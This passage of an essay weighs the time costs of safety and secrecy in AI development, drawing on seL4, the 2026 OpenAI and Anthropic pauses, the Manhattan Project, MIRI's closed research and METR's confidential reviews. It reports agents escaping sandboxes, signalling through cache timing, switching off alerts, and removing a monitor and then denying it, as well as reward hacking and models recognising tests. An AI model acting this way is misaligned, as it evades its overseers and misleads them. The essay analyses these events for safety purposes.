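Changing the kernel means redoing part of the proof. A small local improvement took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and about a week to prove. A change to how programs reply to one another took the longest. It touched less than 5% of the code, but it broke claims that many other parts relied on, and repairing the proof took about one person-year.

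This makes it harder to produce a proof of a system that is still changing quickly, as AI systems are. A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the specification. An engineer can define what it means for a kernel to deliver a message, but nobody has a comparable definition of doing what the user intends.

Developers could more easily use such proofs for the software that confines a model. The seL4 team spent another 4.1 person-years proving that the kernel can keep programs apart, which a large AI company could easily fund. But the proof assumes that the hardware and the management of its caches are correct, which matters because agents can communicate through a cache. When OpenAI set agents to attack its own test environments in the autumn of 2026, some passed messages by changing data in the processor's cache and measuring how long it took to load, according to ETV Bharat's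 *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety before the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It then paused twice in about two months, while Anthropic also made two stops.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
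|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |

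OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first of the company's pauses. OpenAI had used the two weeks to harden its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the work on its next model, Astra, until the teams could move it to more secure machines. The company wrote that the new standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how long the delays were. It later said it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

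The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model got a message out to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face incident had not been enough. This time OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses. They found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, among other problems, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It did not resume training the model involved in the incident, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*.

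Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in the spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to solve honestly. So in April it allowed no changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the software that runs them, and flagged over 10% of them for repair. Starting the same month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped work on most new product features. Teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting set criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

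If those 150 engineers were away for two to three months on average, Anthropic spent 25 to 38 person-years. The seL4 team needed less than that to write its kernel and prove it correct.

The summer pause came after Anthropic found three incidents of its own. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review, and others for a new version of the monitor.

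The most expensive delay may be an indefinite one. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already paid to train it. The rest of the series went ahead, and by 28 October Willison (2026) was writing about the release of GPT-6.1 Terra, which is two places below Astra in OpenAI's naming order. A company that sells several models can evidently hold back its strongest one and still supply its customers, so shelving a model costs it less than a missed launch would cost a startup with one product.

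### How much a pause can tell you

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. This figure isn't good enough to show that safety takes little time or that Coral's 50% was wildly pessimistic, because there are reasons to think it could be too high or too low.

The estimate may be too high, because some of the 25 days may have delayed the company very little. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and staff can still plan the next model when they can't train one.

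An estimate that counts only the pauses in training is probably too low, because security measures continue to slow work after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If computing power is the bottleneck and the company can't get more, ten months of monitored work would take twelve. OpenAI has also reserved what it calls substantial computing power for agents that continuously attack its defences, and it now trains its strongest models on a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. Anthropic has also removed internet access from all its internal evaluations, according to Clubic.

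The pauses also measure a different kind of work from the kind Coral was talking about. She meant the time it takes to build a system securely from the start. OpenAI spent those weeks repairing a system it had already built, so Coral would add them to the careless team's schedule. If a careless developer has to stop every few months to patch its defences, the careful one loses less ground than her formula implies. (A careless developer that doesn't bother to stop gets no such penalty.)

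Anthropic gives a small example of a precaution that was well worth the delay. In February it noticed that a model in training had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer, which suggested that the model was learning to please the grader. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. It suspects that this sort of quality control prevented worse incidents later, and as evidence it cites an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 tasks known to reward cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad. But Anthropic still had its own incidents in the same period, so the checks weren't sufficient.

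The end of a pause does not show that the repairs worked. Within days of OpenAI's restart, an agent on an internal programming job switched off alerts to the security team, and another removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI says both agents had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks a fixed delay is the wrong measure. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. That seems right, but developers currently decide for themselves how much time is enough, with competitors close behind. The pauses of 2026 are good evidence of how much time two companies were willing to give up, but much weaker evidence of how much the work needs.

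### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American atomic bomb project from 1942, wanted each person to know only what the job required. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he described this rule as the heart of security. He also thought it made people work faster, because scientists who knew only about their own task could not get distracted by someone else's. Soares expected secrecy to speed up MIRI too, but for nearly the opposite reason, because his researchers could discuss anything with one another.

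Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb. He said that people who each had part of an answer worked in different compartments, so nobody put the parts together. Szilard and General Groves, who ran the project, loathed each other, and we can't test which of them was right because the project can't be rerun without compartmentalization.

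Richard Feynman gave a more specific example in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. He was in charge of a group of young soldiers who fed numbers into calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, got permission for Feynman to tell them that they were working on a bomb, and they then finished nine problems in three months, which was nine times their earlier rate. The effect of telling them was surely smaller than this, because the group had also found better ways of organising the work, and Feynman may have exaggerated to improve a story he was telling thirty years later. But even a much smaller effect would matter.

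His other story is more worrying for a project that wants to be both secret and safe. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating uranium for the bomb, but the army had not told the staff how the bomb worked. So they didn't know that too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, or that water makes this easier. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed that they were storing it dangerously. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by not telling the people who run its test machines what the models can do.

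Los Alamos itself was much less divided. Oppenheimer insisted that his scientists hold open discussions inside the fence, and Groves reluctantly gave way. Two scientists there separately passed information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of the American design.

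Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb, so he needed most of what he stole to do his job. Groves could have cited the theft as proof that he was right about open discussion, but strict compartments would still have given Fuchs most of that information. Compartments limit what each spy can take, but they help least against spies in the most important compartment.

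Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and David Holloway reaches about the same conclusion in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The Soviet test came four years after the American one, so without the spies the gap might have been five or six years. Some historians think the spies saved less time, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and could not have used a finished design until it had enough. The American government had also published an official account of the project within days of bombing Japan, which described the methods that had worked.

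The United States kept a four-year lead even though the Soviet Union had the American bomb design. Much of that lead came from factories and uranium, and an AI developer with far more chips than its rivals might be in a similar position. Even if a group with stolen ideas needs only a tenth of the labour, as Yudkowsky expected, the Soviet case suggests that the time it needs may fall by much less than the labour does.

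### Inventions under secrecy orders

Wartime patent secrecy orders provide a much larger sample than a single project for studying how secrecy affects research in general. From 1940 to 1945, the US patent office issued these orders on about 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An inventor who received one could not publish the invention or file for a patent abroad, and the office stopped processing the application. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

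The economist Daniel Gross compared these inventions with others from the same period and technical fields in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). He found that the orders kept the technology out of public view, but also reduced the number of later inventions that built on it and made the inventions harder to turn into products. Some companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after most of the orders had ended.

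For Yudkowsky, the purpose of secrecy would be to reduce follow-on inventions by careless AGI developers. MIRI found the same effect to be a drawback, because it also slowed other alignment researchers. Gross's result suggests that secrecy can have both effects, and that they can last for many years after it ends. The result can't be converted into months of delay for an AI project, though, because the government imposed these secrecy orders on inventors who wanted to publish, and patents only roughly measure how fast knowledge in a field grows.

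### Five levels of security

Closing research costs little money, since it consists mostly of not publishing. Stopping thieves is a much bigger job. The usual yardstick for AI companies comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which asked in 2024 what it would take to protect a model's weights. These are the numbers that a model consists of after training, and anybody who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND's researchers described 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should defeat:

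| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade for operational security is close to level 4. Level 5 is nearer to the military-grade security that he was wary of. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's conclusion that private companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help, which supports his worry about who could provide that level of security.

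As well as securing its computers, a developer at level 5 would have to vet its staff, guard its buildings and check its chip suppliers, on the assumption that a foreign intelligence service is targeting all of these at once. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which about 50 people from AI companies, government and the security field are trying to work out how to do this. The project aims to make American developers able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. The task force says that current best practice falls short of this level, and thinks that on the present path nobody is likely to reach it before AI can automate AI research.

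Three to six months is a target for the switch, and the task force does not estimate how much more slowly researchers would work afterwards. The slowdown could be large. According to Clubic, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has said that fully disconnecting the servers from the internet would require research teams to practically live inside the data centres, "in Iowa or wherever else in the world". OpenAI compromised by keeping only the models offline while researchers still run their experiments remotely. That may keep a model contained, but each remote connection also gives a thief a way to get in.

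How much level 5 would slow researchers is unknown. Roughly, a two-year project would take less than three months longer if level 5 made them 10% slower, and about ten months longer if it made them 30% slower.

### Thieves with a staff pass

The cases that have come to court since 2025 required far less than a top-priority state operation. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account over about a year, while he was involved with technology companies in China. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. The complaint gives only xAI's side, but it describes much the same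 method.

In both cases the company accused someone it had hired of taking documents they had access to through their job. Neither case was about stolen weights. Guards and offline machines would have helped less than two level 3 measures, compartmentalization and checks on what staff copy. Companies also find it hard to know what uncaught thieves have taken, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such theft happens.

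### Set against one or two years

We can compare these delays with the lead that Yudkowsky asked for by considering a project that would take careless builders two years. Coral says that careful builders would need at least one more year.

The figures from 2026 give a similar total. Monitoring at OpenAI's rate would add up to five months, if it applied to all of the project's computing and the project could not buy more. Pauses like OpenAI's, once a year, would add nearly two. Switching to level 5 would add three to six months, if the task force meets its target and the project can't do other work meanwhile. That comes to between nine months and a year, not counting slower research under tight security. The sum is crude, and it would be smaller if most of this work can run in parallel, but it suggests that Coral's figure was reasonable for AI.

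Such a project would use up a one-year lead by the time it finished. A two-year lead, which Yudkowsky graded "adequate", would leave about twelve months. He thought the builders could not use their AGI safely for the first year, so on these numbers the lead would be just long enough, and only if nothing else went wrong.

Real leads are shorter. Epoch AI puts the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four months, which would cover one or several 11-day pauses but not a year of careful building. A short lead also weakens the case for security that causes long delays. Suppose level 5 security cuts the chance of losing the design from 100% to 50%, and delays the project by three to six months. A project two years ahead would save a year of lead on average, which is more than the delay. A project four months ahead would save only two months on average, which is less than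 the delay.

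## What happened at MIRI under its own policy

MIRI is the best-documented case of a safety organisation that kept its research private by default. In 2018 Soares wrote down what he expected MIRI to gain and lose from the policy, and MIRI kept publishing accounts of its staff, its finances and, in general terms, its research. MIRI was not racing a rival to finish an AGI, so the effect of its secrecy can't be measured in months of lead.

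### The closed programme and the open one

Soares gave only an outline of the closed work. The work came from ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, and Fallenstein had started on its predecessor about three years earlier. The most ambitious part was the search for a replacement for gradient descent. The new method had to be broadly applicable and much easier to align than today's machine learning, but it did not have to be faster or easier to use. The team also looked for parts of thinking that people could see into clearly, and experimented on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into software.

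MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, which the seL4 team had used for its prototype. They also wanted to hire engineers. MIRI's older research had needed a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work.

Soares admitted that the signs of progress were mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. A sceptic to whom MIRI had shown the research might still have been unconvinced. The team was confident, though, and he wrote that none of them expected the research to die soon.

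MIRI kept publishing some of its mathematical research. Its biggest publication of 2018 was *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. They asked how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but an agent in the real world is smaller than its surroundings, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another.

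Garrabrant had also registered predictions of how much progress MIRI would make in 2018. MIRI published them in its review of the year, next to his scores for the work it had released (1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest):

| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Handing tasks to another agent reliably | 2 | 1 |
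| Keeping an agent's parts aligned with the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short in three of five areas. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores could not show how its research had gone overall. MIRI then stopped registering predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose the following year. Outsiders lost one of their few ways to compare MIRI's results with its hopes.

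### Recruitment

Soares had conceded that secrecy would make it harder to attract and judge new researchers. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten within two years. Three joined in 2018, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced five more and a sixth who would start in February. This brought the total to eight by the deadline and nine soon after, close to the target. Most of them joined after MIRI announced the policy.

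MIRI put a lot of effort into recruiting. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for programmers and computer scientists, which produced one full-time hire and four interns. It also spent about $170,000 on nine interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average. In November 2019 Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach and most of the rest on closed research. He warned readers that he couldn't answer many questions about that research. Not all of the recruiting effort was due to secrecy, since MIRI began its recruiting drive before it announced the policy and would have needed more engineers anyway.

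Evan Hubinger, one of MIRI's 2019 hires, had interned there and had written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on inner alignment, with Garrabrant and three people from outside the institute. Working together on a public paper gives both sides a good chance to see whether they suit each other. Soares was afraid of losing this way of recruiting, which MIRI could still use because it had kept part of its research open.

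### Donors

MIRI opened its first fundraiser under the policy on 26 November 2018, four days after the announcement. MIRI (2018) recorded $946,981 from 345 donors, which was short of its second target of $1.2 million. A year later the goal was $1 million, according to MIRI (2019), but MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported only about $526,000 from some 240 donors. The money had fallen by 44% and the number of donors by 30%. (The real drop in money may have been smaller, because matching schemes had helped the 2018 total and some matching money for 2019 was still to come.)

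MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) named the policy as one possible reason for the fall in donations. Some donors disagreed with the policy, and others felt they could not compare MIRI with other places to give without more published research. Several had told MIRI this. The review also cited the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which was much lower than in 2017. Some donors had said they were waiting for it to recover. But cryptocurrency was already well below its 2017 peak during the 2018 fundraiser, so this explains a fall since 2017 better than a fall since 2018. MIRI did not know how much each factor mattered.

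Donors had found MIRI hard to judge even when it published by default. Larks compares the yearly output of AI safety organisations with their budgets for donors. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, Larks found the quality of MIRI's research up to 2017 hard to judge independently, because it was technical and abstract and because readers had to share much of MIRI's long-term vision to see the point of it. Donors could at least ask a mathematician to read the papers then. Under the new policy, anyone using Larks's method would know MIRI's budget but not most of its output.

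MIRI's income grew even though it lost small donors. In 2018 it received $5.1 million, 27% of it from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, 69% of it from Open Philanthropy. MIRI's spending roughly doubled over the same period, from $3.75 million to more than $7.4 million, though part of the increase was the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for what happened to the research. Secrecy may also have suited this kind of funding, because a large grantmaker can ask for a private explanation and someone who gives $2,000 usually can't.

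### "Largely failed"

MIRI's review of 2018 called progress on the new research "steady and significant", though much slower than MIRI wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of building software. In December 2019, MIRI again reported "steady progress" but said the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

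Outsiders who had read the first two reports had little warning of the third, and no results from which to form their own opinion. MIRI does deserve credit for saying plainly that it had failed, because hardly anyone outside could have contradicted it if it had reported steady progress for another year.

Soares was not sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy, although it could have contributed to poor execution or to a flawed theory. An outside critic might have spotted a mistake in the theory in 2018. But most critics would have needed months to learn what MIRI was doing, and in Soares's experience even people who had read its public papers often misunderstood them.

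He also wrote that the work had moved too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. This casts some doubt on his expectation that the policy would speed up research, but doesn't disprove it. If the programme would have taken twenty years in public and ten in private, secrecy would have doubled its speed, but the work would still have been too slow for somebody who expected AGI in five.

The nearest thing to a comparison group is MIRI's own open research, which did produce things that other people could use. In 2020 MIRI singled out two of them as its most interesting public work:

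- Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment.
- Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering.

This comparison isn't fair either, because the open work built on years of earlier results and did not have to deliver a working alternative to gradient descent. MIRI also warned that its public research was not representative of its research as a whole.

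The effect of the secrecy policy is hard to isolate because too much else changed at the same time. MIRI doubled its research team, began a new kind of work, and moved most of its operations to rural areas when the pandemic began. Many researchers said that living and working together somewhere quiet was surprisingly helpful and that their research felt faster. The evidence for the secrecy policy was also self-reported, by researchers who said they thought more freely when their work was private. The biggest result of the seemingly faster work in 2020 was the decision to abandon the programme. That may have been a good decision, but it shows that a feeling of speed is weak evidence of progress.

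### What other researchers missed

Neither the 2020 statement nor the strategy MIRI published in 2024 mentions releasing the results of the closed programme. While working on the new research, Soares came across a solution to an older problem about how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and he said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI's review of 2018 still called the paper forthcoming, and it does not appear among the write-ups MIRI listed for 2020.

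Soares had doubted that outsiders would miss much. He was probably right about most machine-learning researchers, but less so about the few who also wanted an alternative to gradient descent. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, calls MIRI's secrecy understandable but complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out.

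A well-described failure can save other people a lot of work. If five groups would each spend a year on an approach MIRI already knew to be hopeless, a write-up that took MIRI three months would save nearly five years. The 2020 statement can't do this because it doesn't describe the approach. It also leaves open whether the idea was bad or MIRI carried it out badly, which a new group would need to know before deciding whether to try again.

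Secrecy must have deprived MIRI of some scientific feedback, but nobody can measure criticism that people never had the chance to make. MIRI's record contains less evidence about this drawback than about the other four that Soares conceded.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares also expected that keeping secrets would take effort and strain relations between people. The fullest account of this comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She left before MIRI announced the policy, and she describes the period when it was taking shape.

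Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) also covers the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI. She wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit it existed. Researchers were instead to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, saying that open discussion might bring it closer.

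In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of progress at a decent pace. People constantly encouraged her to think about the harm that publishing might do, but not about the good it might do or the harm of keeping quiet. For instance, MIRI held back some mathematics about extortion without saying much about what harm publishing it would do.

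Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. But he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him, which he said had happened often towards the end of her time at MIRI. In one conversation, she had taken him to mean that all the pieces of an AGI were already available and that she could work out how to combine them. He remembered saying, in exasperation, that for all anyone knew the missing ideas were already in print. He had wanted to show her that she couldn't be confident AGI was far away.

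He also remembered the rule about colleagues differently. In his version, several researchers wanted to do closed work and could not decide how much of it to hide, including whether to keep the list of people on a project secret. He told them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they would stop debating privacy and get back to research. Taylor answered that she clearly remembered leaders presenting the rule at a meeting. She had complained about it, and thought they might have changed it afterwards. She accepted that not everyone remembered the rule. A MIRI employee who had not worked with her criticised the second post more harshly, for mixing what she had observed with what she had inferred.

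Readers disagreed about whether such a rule would make sense. One thought it would not, because a group that wanted an edge over the rest of the world should let its own researchers talk freely. Another replied that armies and security engineers limit what each person knows because even trustworthy people sometimes slip up. A third pointed out that this rule concealed only who was on a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build an AGI.

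If MIRI had kept the rule after 2018, it would have lost much of the benefit that Soares claimed for the policy, because researchers could not have talked freely even with one another. We can't tell from Taylor's account whether MIRI kept it. Even in Soares's version, researchers spent their time on what to keep secret instead of on the research, which is evidence of the overhead he had predicted.

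Taylor's most serious complaint, which does not depend on anybody's memory of a conversation, is that MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because of what it said it might achieve, but withheld the information they needed to judge those claims. MIRI said this information was dangerous, but it also withheld what they needed to judge the danger, so they had to trust the leaders on both points.

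She did not think secret knowledge always has this problem. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians used secret methods to win contests. A man who could solve a rival's equations proved that he knew something without having to explain his method. MIRI had nothing similar to offer, since Soares himself called its demonstrations weak.

### The turn to policy and communication

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for more promising plans. It continued some work on the 2017 programme and on its older mathematical research, and wrote up many of its general views on the dangers of AI. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI said that policy and communication would probably take priority over research from then on. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

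This reversed the priorities of 2018, when Soares wrote that MIRI was aiming only at research progress and that others were better placed to influence people. MIRI had since lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought that in the longer run MIRI had more to contribute through research, including research that could support safety standards. By the end of that year, MIRI was building up teams for communications and for technical work on governance (MIRI, 2024).

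The change of strategy also weakens the case for keeping the old results private, which was strongest if AGI was a long way off. Most of MIRI's researchers took part in an internal poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. After seeing GPT-4, some at MIRI had also come to think that developers might need few or no further algorithmic advances to build it. If they are right, an abandoned alternative to gradient descent is unlikely to bring AGI closer. MIRI could still answer that it can't be sure where an idea will lead, or that its staff have more urgent things to write.

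## What outsiders can check when a developer is closed

Donors who found MIRI impossible to judge could decline to fund it, but nobody can opt out of an AGI, so a closed AGI project needs more trust than MIRI did. The public has to believe that trustworthy people are in charge, that the safety-story is true, and that the engineers are competent enough to know whether it is. Yudkowsky himself says that people without security mindset can't tell who has it, so most of the public can't judge the engineers' competence by looking at the staff.

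But his reasons for secrecy mostly apply to people who might use what they learned to build an AGI. A reviewer who has no data centre and has promised to keep the designs confidential is a much smaller danger. A developer can therefore hide its designs from rivals and still show them to a few outsiders. By late 2026, some of the largest companies had begun to do so.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) shows the public very little. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Singh quotes its website's promise of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* SSI intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

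Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has plenty of money for this. A July 2026 deal with the chip maker Nvidia will increase its computing power about tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Singh gives its total funding as $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion in August and reported that a first product might be close.

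SSI's updates page (SSI, 2025) showed two notices in September 2025, more than a year after the company began. One announced that the company had raised $1 billion. The other announced that Gross had left and Sutskever was now chief executive, and added: "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

SSI may well know what to do, but outsiders can see only that it is rich and keeps quiet. That gives them some evidence on two of Yudkowsky's six dimensions and very little on the other four. Yudkowsky's Mr Topaz, who lacks a security mindset, could publish the same promise on his own website. A company without a product also has no customers to discover its model's faults, whereas people all over the world try to make ChatGPT misbehave without being paid.

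Nvidia reportedly saw some of SSI's research, but it is an investor and also supplies the chips, and investors mainly want to know whether research will make money. Other new laboratories also disclose little. Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new AI laboratories that had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

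### Models in use before release

Companies with products also have models that the public can't try. Outside testers used to get the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is inadequate. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which testers can't examine if they get only the model. The model may also behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

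The July attack on Hugging Face supports the argument made by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so testing models before release would not have caught them.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, staff told METR that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are not very reliable judges of their own productivity, and customers could not judge the model for themselves because they didn't have it.

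Outsiders who see only released models can also misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. With the internal models included, Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The uncertainty is wide (1.5 to 2.8 times), but even the low end is a clear acceleration.

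A few outsiders have had inside access to more than one company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

### Reviewing in confidence

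METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of how confidential review works. Anthropic argued in the report that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It removed five passages from the public version but gave METR the full text. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

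METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several steps in the argument weak. Claude might have detected that Anthropic was testing its alignment, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer would not have that evidence for a model that only the company uses.

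Anthropic later revised the report. METR also reviewed the revision, published both reviews, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. This is a useful precaution because a developer could otherwise correct whatever the reviewer disliked and publish only the favorable review.

Reviewers can also check what the developer has removed. In October 2025, in its first review of this kind, METR found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but they no longer had to rely only on the company's word that the redactions were reasonable.

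METR has also published unfavourable findings. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report and gave METR much more access later that year. This is only one case, but it is evidence that a reviewer can criticise a developer without losing access.

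The August investigation of OpenAI's agents was less orderly because METR and Redwood were looking into an accident instead of checking a finished argument. The transcripts OpenAI gave them were enough for a second opinion on the agents' motives and on tampering with the records. But outsiders can't easily tell whether records are complete when they come from the company being investigated.

### What METR could not publish

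In November 2026 METR published a much larger study, based on about 11 weeks of internal data from Anthropic and interviews with its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains the terms. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing evidence. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

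METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty might have reached a different conclusion from it. Mowshowitz complained that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which someone trying to predict the next year would want.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but he thought revealing what was behind the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about leaked ideas. McCandlish also said the information was commercially sensitive. An outsider can't separate the two motives, since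 anything that helps rivals go faster also helps them compete. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

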